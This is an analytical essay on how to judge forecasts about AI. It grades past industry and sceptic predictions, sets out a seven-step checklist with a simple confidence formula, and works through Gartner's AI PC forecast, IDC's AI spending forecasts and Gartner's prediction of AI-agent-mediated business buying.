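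Executives still seem to name dates that are too early. Todd suggests that what AI company leaders expect in six months will happen in six to 18 months. He considers this a good record, and it is for someone who wants to know where AI is heading, but the tally would count anything that took longer than six months as a miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only the mathematics gold medal as a hit among five settled forecasts. The four misses include claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site names no authors and looks for the loudest claims, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

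Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. They deserve only modest credit, because no change over 18 months was the safest prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a harder test that is not yet resolved. The median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies. The questions cover 2026, 2030 and 2040.

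The record of mid-2010s forecasts is still a reasonable guide to judging predictions about when products will arrive and how jobs will change, but a reader who used it to lower forecasts of test scores or AI revenue would have made those forecasts less accurate.

### Seven steps for a new forecast

A reader who meets a new forecast can work through these steps in about an hour.

1. Decide whether it concerns capability, deployment, adoption, a market or labour. If it mixes two of these, treat them as separate forecasts.
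2. Find the original statement and copy out the quantity, the population and the date.
3. Check who defines the outcome and who will measure it. If the forecaster does both, look for an outside measurement.
4. Ask what has to be true for the evidence to lead to the forecast, such as that people who own a device will use it for something new.
5. Look up how the forecaster, or others like it, did on the same kind of question.
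6. Turn the single figure into a range by dividing it by the largest and smallest ratio errors of similar past forecasts.
7. Write down what would count as failure, and when to check.

Step 6 needs some idea of how much confidence the range deserves. Suppose a reader has n past errors, and the new forecast is no different in kind from the old ones. If we put all n + 1 errors in order of size, the new one is equally likely to take any place. It lies outside the old ones only if it comes first or last, so the chance that it falls between them is:

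(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With five past cases, the chance that a new case falls within their range is 67%. Reaching 90% takes 19 cases, and with only one case the chance is zero. These figures assume that the cases are independent of one another.

Step 7 also matters for sceptics. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, the roboticist Brooks promises to score his predictions every January until 2036. But nobody else could score his prediction that the dexterity of humanoid robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands".

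### Will every new office PC be an AI PC?

Gartner (May 2024) forecast that "100% of enterprise PC purchases will be an AI PC" by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away.

This is a narrow adoption forecast. Gartner defined an AI PC as a PC with a neural processing unit, a part of the chip that runs AI tasks using little power. The forecast will come true if companies buy such machines, even if their staff never use the unit. It covers only companies' purchases, so a count of all PCs sold would not show whether it was right.

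Gartner supplied the definition and also counts PCs, but other firms count them too, and the firms' figures differ even for something as simple as total shipments. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that shipments fell by 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026. *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (Kang, 2026) gives a fall of 21%, and ITPro reported that Gartner's figure was nearly a quarter.

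Gartner didn't publish its reasoning, but it probably started from what chipmakers planned to sell. That is a safer basis than most, because companies don't have to want the new unit, only to buy a new computer once the older chips are no longer sold. Its weakness is that some companies buy the cheapest model available, and prices have risen. In *The AI Supercycle*, a presentation for IDC, Whalen (2026) expected the average PC to cost $1,083 this year, up from $946 in 2025. The fall in shipments is not itself evidence about the share of AI PCs, since it could affect AI PCs and other PCs equally.

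In the tally, analyst firms got two of 11 adoption forecasts right, or 18%. With so few cases, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 48%. The closest past examples are the forecasts of smart speaker ownership, which were 1.3 to 1.5 times the actual figures. If a forecast of 100% were too high by the same factor, the actual figure would be 67% to 77%. That range is only a rough guide, because the smart speaker forecasts all covered one product in the same few years. Unlike most forecasts, a forecast of 100% can be wrong only by being too high.

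Taken literally, the forecast fails if one company buys one PC without the unit. Under the tally's more generous rule for quantities, it passes if at least 80% of the PCs companies buy have one. A fair test would use purchases from October to December 2026, which nobody can count until January 2027. The forecast seems to have about a one-in-three chance of passing the 80% test. That is somewhat better than the analysts' record, because PCs will come with the chips whether or not buyers ask for them.

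### IDC's $632 billion for 2028

IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) gives a clear figure and date. It covers software, hardware and services, and counts an application only if AI is "central and critical" to what it does. IDC will also measure the result, and an outside figure can't easily replace its own. Gartner's total for 2026, for example, is 2.8 times IDC's.

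IDC expected growth of 29.0% a year, which implies spending of about $228 billion in 2024. Its earlier figure for 2020 was $50.1 billion. If the two figures cover the same things, spending had been growing by 46% a year, so IDC was assuming a sharp slowdown. Growth of 46% a year would have raised spending to about $1.04 trillion by 2028. There was some reason to take that figure seriously, because individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study did no better than a simple extension of the current trend.

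IDC's own record offers one comparable case, the forecast for 2020 that nearly matched its later figure. Adding four forecasts from other firms gives enough for a rough range:

| Past market forecast | Ratio error | $632 billion divided by that error |
|---|---|---|
| OC&C, voice shopping in 2022 | At least 2 | $316 billion or less |
| Gartner, consulting on smart machines in 2021 | 1.21 | $520 billion |
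| IDC, all AI in 2020 | 0.94 | $670 billion |
| Accenture, health AI in 2021 | 0.96 or 0.63 | $660 billion or $1.0 trillion |
| Tractica, business AI in 2024 | About 0.05, against IDC's implied figure | About $13 trillion |

The full range, from $316 billion or less to $13 trillion, is too wide for any company to plan with, and the formula gives it only 67% confidence. A reader in 2024 would have been tempted to leave out Tractica's forecast, which was for nine years ahead and covered a narrower category. The other four forecasts give a far more convenient range, with a top of $1.0 trillion, but confidence in it is only 60%.

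That choice would have been a mistake. IDC has since raised its figures twice. The table fills in the years between its published numbers by assuming constant growth:

| IDC's forecast from | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $380 billion | $632 billion |
| August 2025 | About $570 billion | About $990 billion |
| March 2026 | $940 billion | About $1.6 trillion |

The first and third rows come from the same IDC spending guide. The middle row comes from IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025), which draws on a different IDC publication, so a change of category may account for part of the rise. If Whalen's figures prove accurate, spending will pass the level IDC forecast for 2028 two years early, and the original forecast will have a ratio error of about 0.4.

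Under the tally's rule, the forecast comes true if IDC's final figure for 2028 is between $506 billion and $790 billion. For now the forecast looks much too low, because spending would have to fall by at least 16% from this year's expected level to reach that range. That could happen if the big technology companies cut back sharply on data centres.

### AI agents that do companies' buying

In October 2025, Gartner predicted that by 2028, "90% of B2B buying will be AI agent intermediated", with over $15 trillion of spending passing through "AI agent exchanges". B2B buying means purchases that companies make from each other.

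The statement's adoption forecast (90% of buying) is hard to reconcile with its market forecast ($15 trillion). If $15 trillion were 90% of the total, companies would buy less than $17 trillion of goods and services from each other. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so the real total must be far higher. Gartner presumably expects most of the buying that involves agents to happen outside the exchanges, but it doesn't say so.

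The forecast also leaves "intermediated" undefined. It could mean that an agent chooses a supplier and places the order, or only that it draws up a list for a purchasing manager. On the second reading, a company that adds an AI search box to its purchasing software could count all its orders as intermediated. Nobody has an obvious reason to measure this, so a scorer would probably need a survey asking purchasing managers what share of their spending an agent handled.

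The forecast will come true on the stricter reading only if agents that can place an order in a demonstration can also handle contracts, disputes and fraud, and companies trust them to do it. Gartner was wrong about something similar in 2015, when it expected independent software agents to take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020. In its 2025 list, it predicts that 20% of monetary transactions will be programmable by 2030, to give AI agents "economic agency".

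Three groups of past adoption forecasts give a range of likely outcomes for Gartner's 90% forecast. Forecasts of smart speaker ownership were at least 1.3 times too high, the popular claim about voice search was two to four times too high, and IHS's forecast of self-driving car sales was about 40 times too high. Dividing 90% by 1.3 and by 40 gives a range of 2% to 69%. Three cases support only 50% confidence in that range, so the formula assigns a 25% chance to outcomes on each side of it. A 25% chance of more than 69% seems too high, because Gartner said seven months later that most organisations were using AI for small, tactical improvements. A chance of under 10% that the forecast will come true seems more realistic.

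The forecast fails if agents choose the supplier or place the order for less than 72% of companies' spending by 31 December 2028. Readers can check its progress before then. If the share were 5% at the end of 2026, for example, it would have to grow almost fourfold in each of the next two years, reaching about 19% by the end of 2027. If a survey found 8% at that point, that would be a good reason to stop planning around the forecast.

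Two other predictions on Gartner's list are due this month, but their wording makes them hard to score. One is that "death by AI" legal claims will exceed 2,000. Gartner doesn't explain whether a claim has to reach court, or whether a lawsuit by 50 families counts once or 50 times. The other is that half of the world's organisations will require AI-free skills tests because AI use has weakened people's critical thinking. Even a perfect survey of hiring would not show that weaker critical thinking was the reason for the tests.

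### The cost of discounting everything

Halving every figure the industry publishes, as someone who had studied the forecasts of the 2010s might have done, makes a forecast that is already too low even less accurate. In May 2024 it would have been a sensible precaution with Gartner's forecast about office PCs. But in the same press release, Gartner forecast that sales of AI accelerators for servers, the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centres, would rise from $21 billion in 2024 to only $33 billion in 2028. In November 2026 Gartner put spending on AI-optimised servers in 2026 at $527.6 billion. Even if accelerators made up only a tenth of the cost, they would come to $53 billion, so halving the 2028 forecast would have doubled an already large error.

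Professional sceptics have done badly on the same questions. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the AI industry. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew by 22% the following year, to $201 billion, and its profit grew by 20%. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

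A manager who stopped listening to AI forecasts in 2018 would have been unprepared for what followed ChatGPT. But listening might not have helped, because a manager who believed all of the industry's forecasts from those years would have bought the wrong things and still expected too little of AI.

Discounting a forecast fails because it lowers the whole range, while past forecasts erred in both directions. A wider range is harder to use, but it can still guide a decision if the reader compares the costs of being wrong. Suppose a wholesaler thinks there is a 10% chance that Gartner is right about AI agents, and that being ready would then be worth $2 million. The expected benefit of being ready is $200,000, which justifies a $50,000 trial but not a $1 million rebuild of the whole sales system, at least until the survey figures start to rise.
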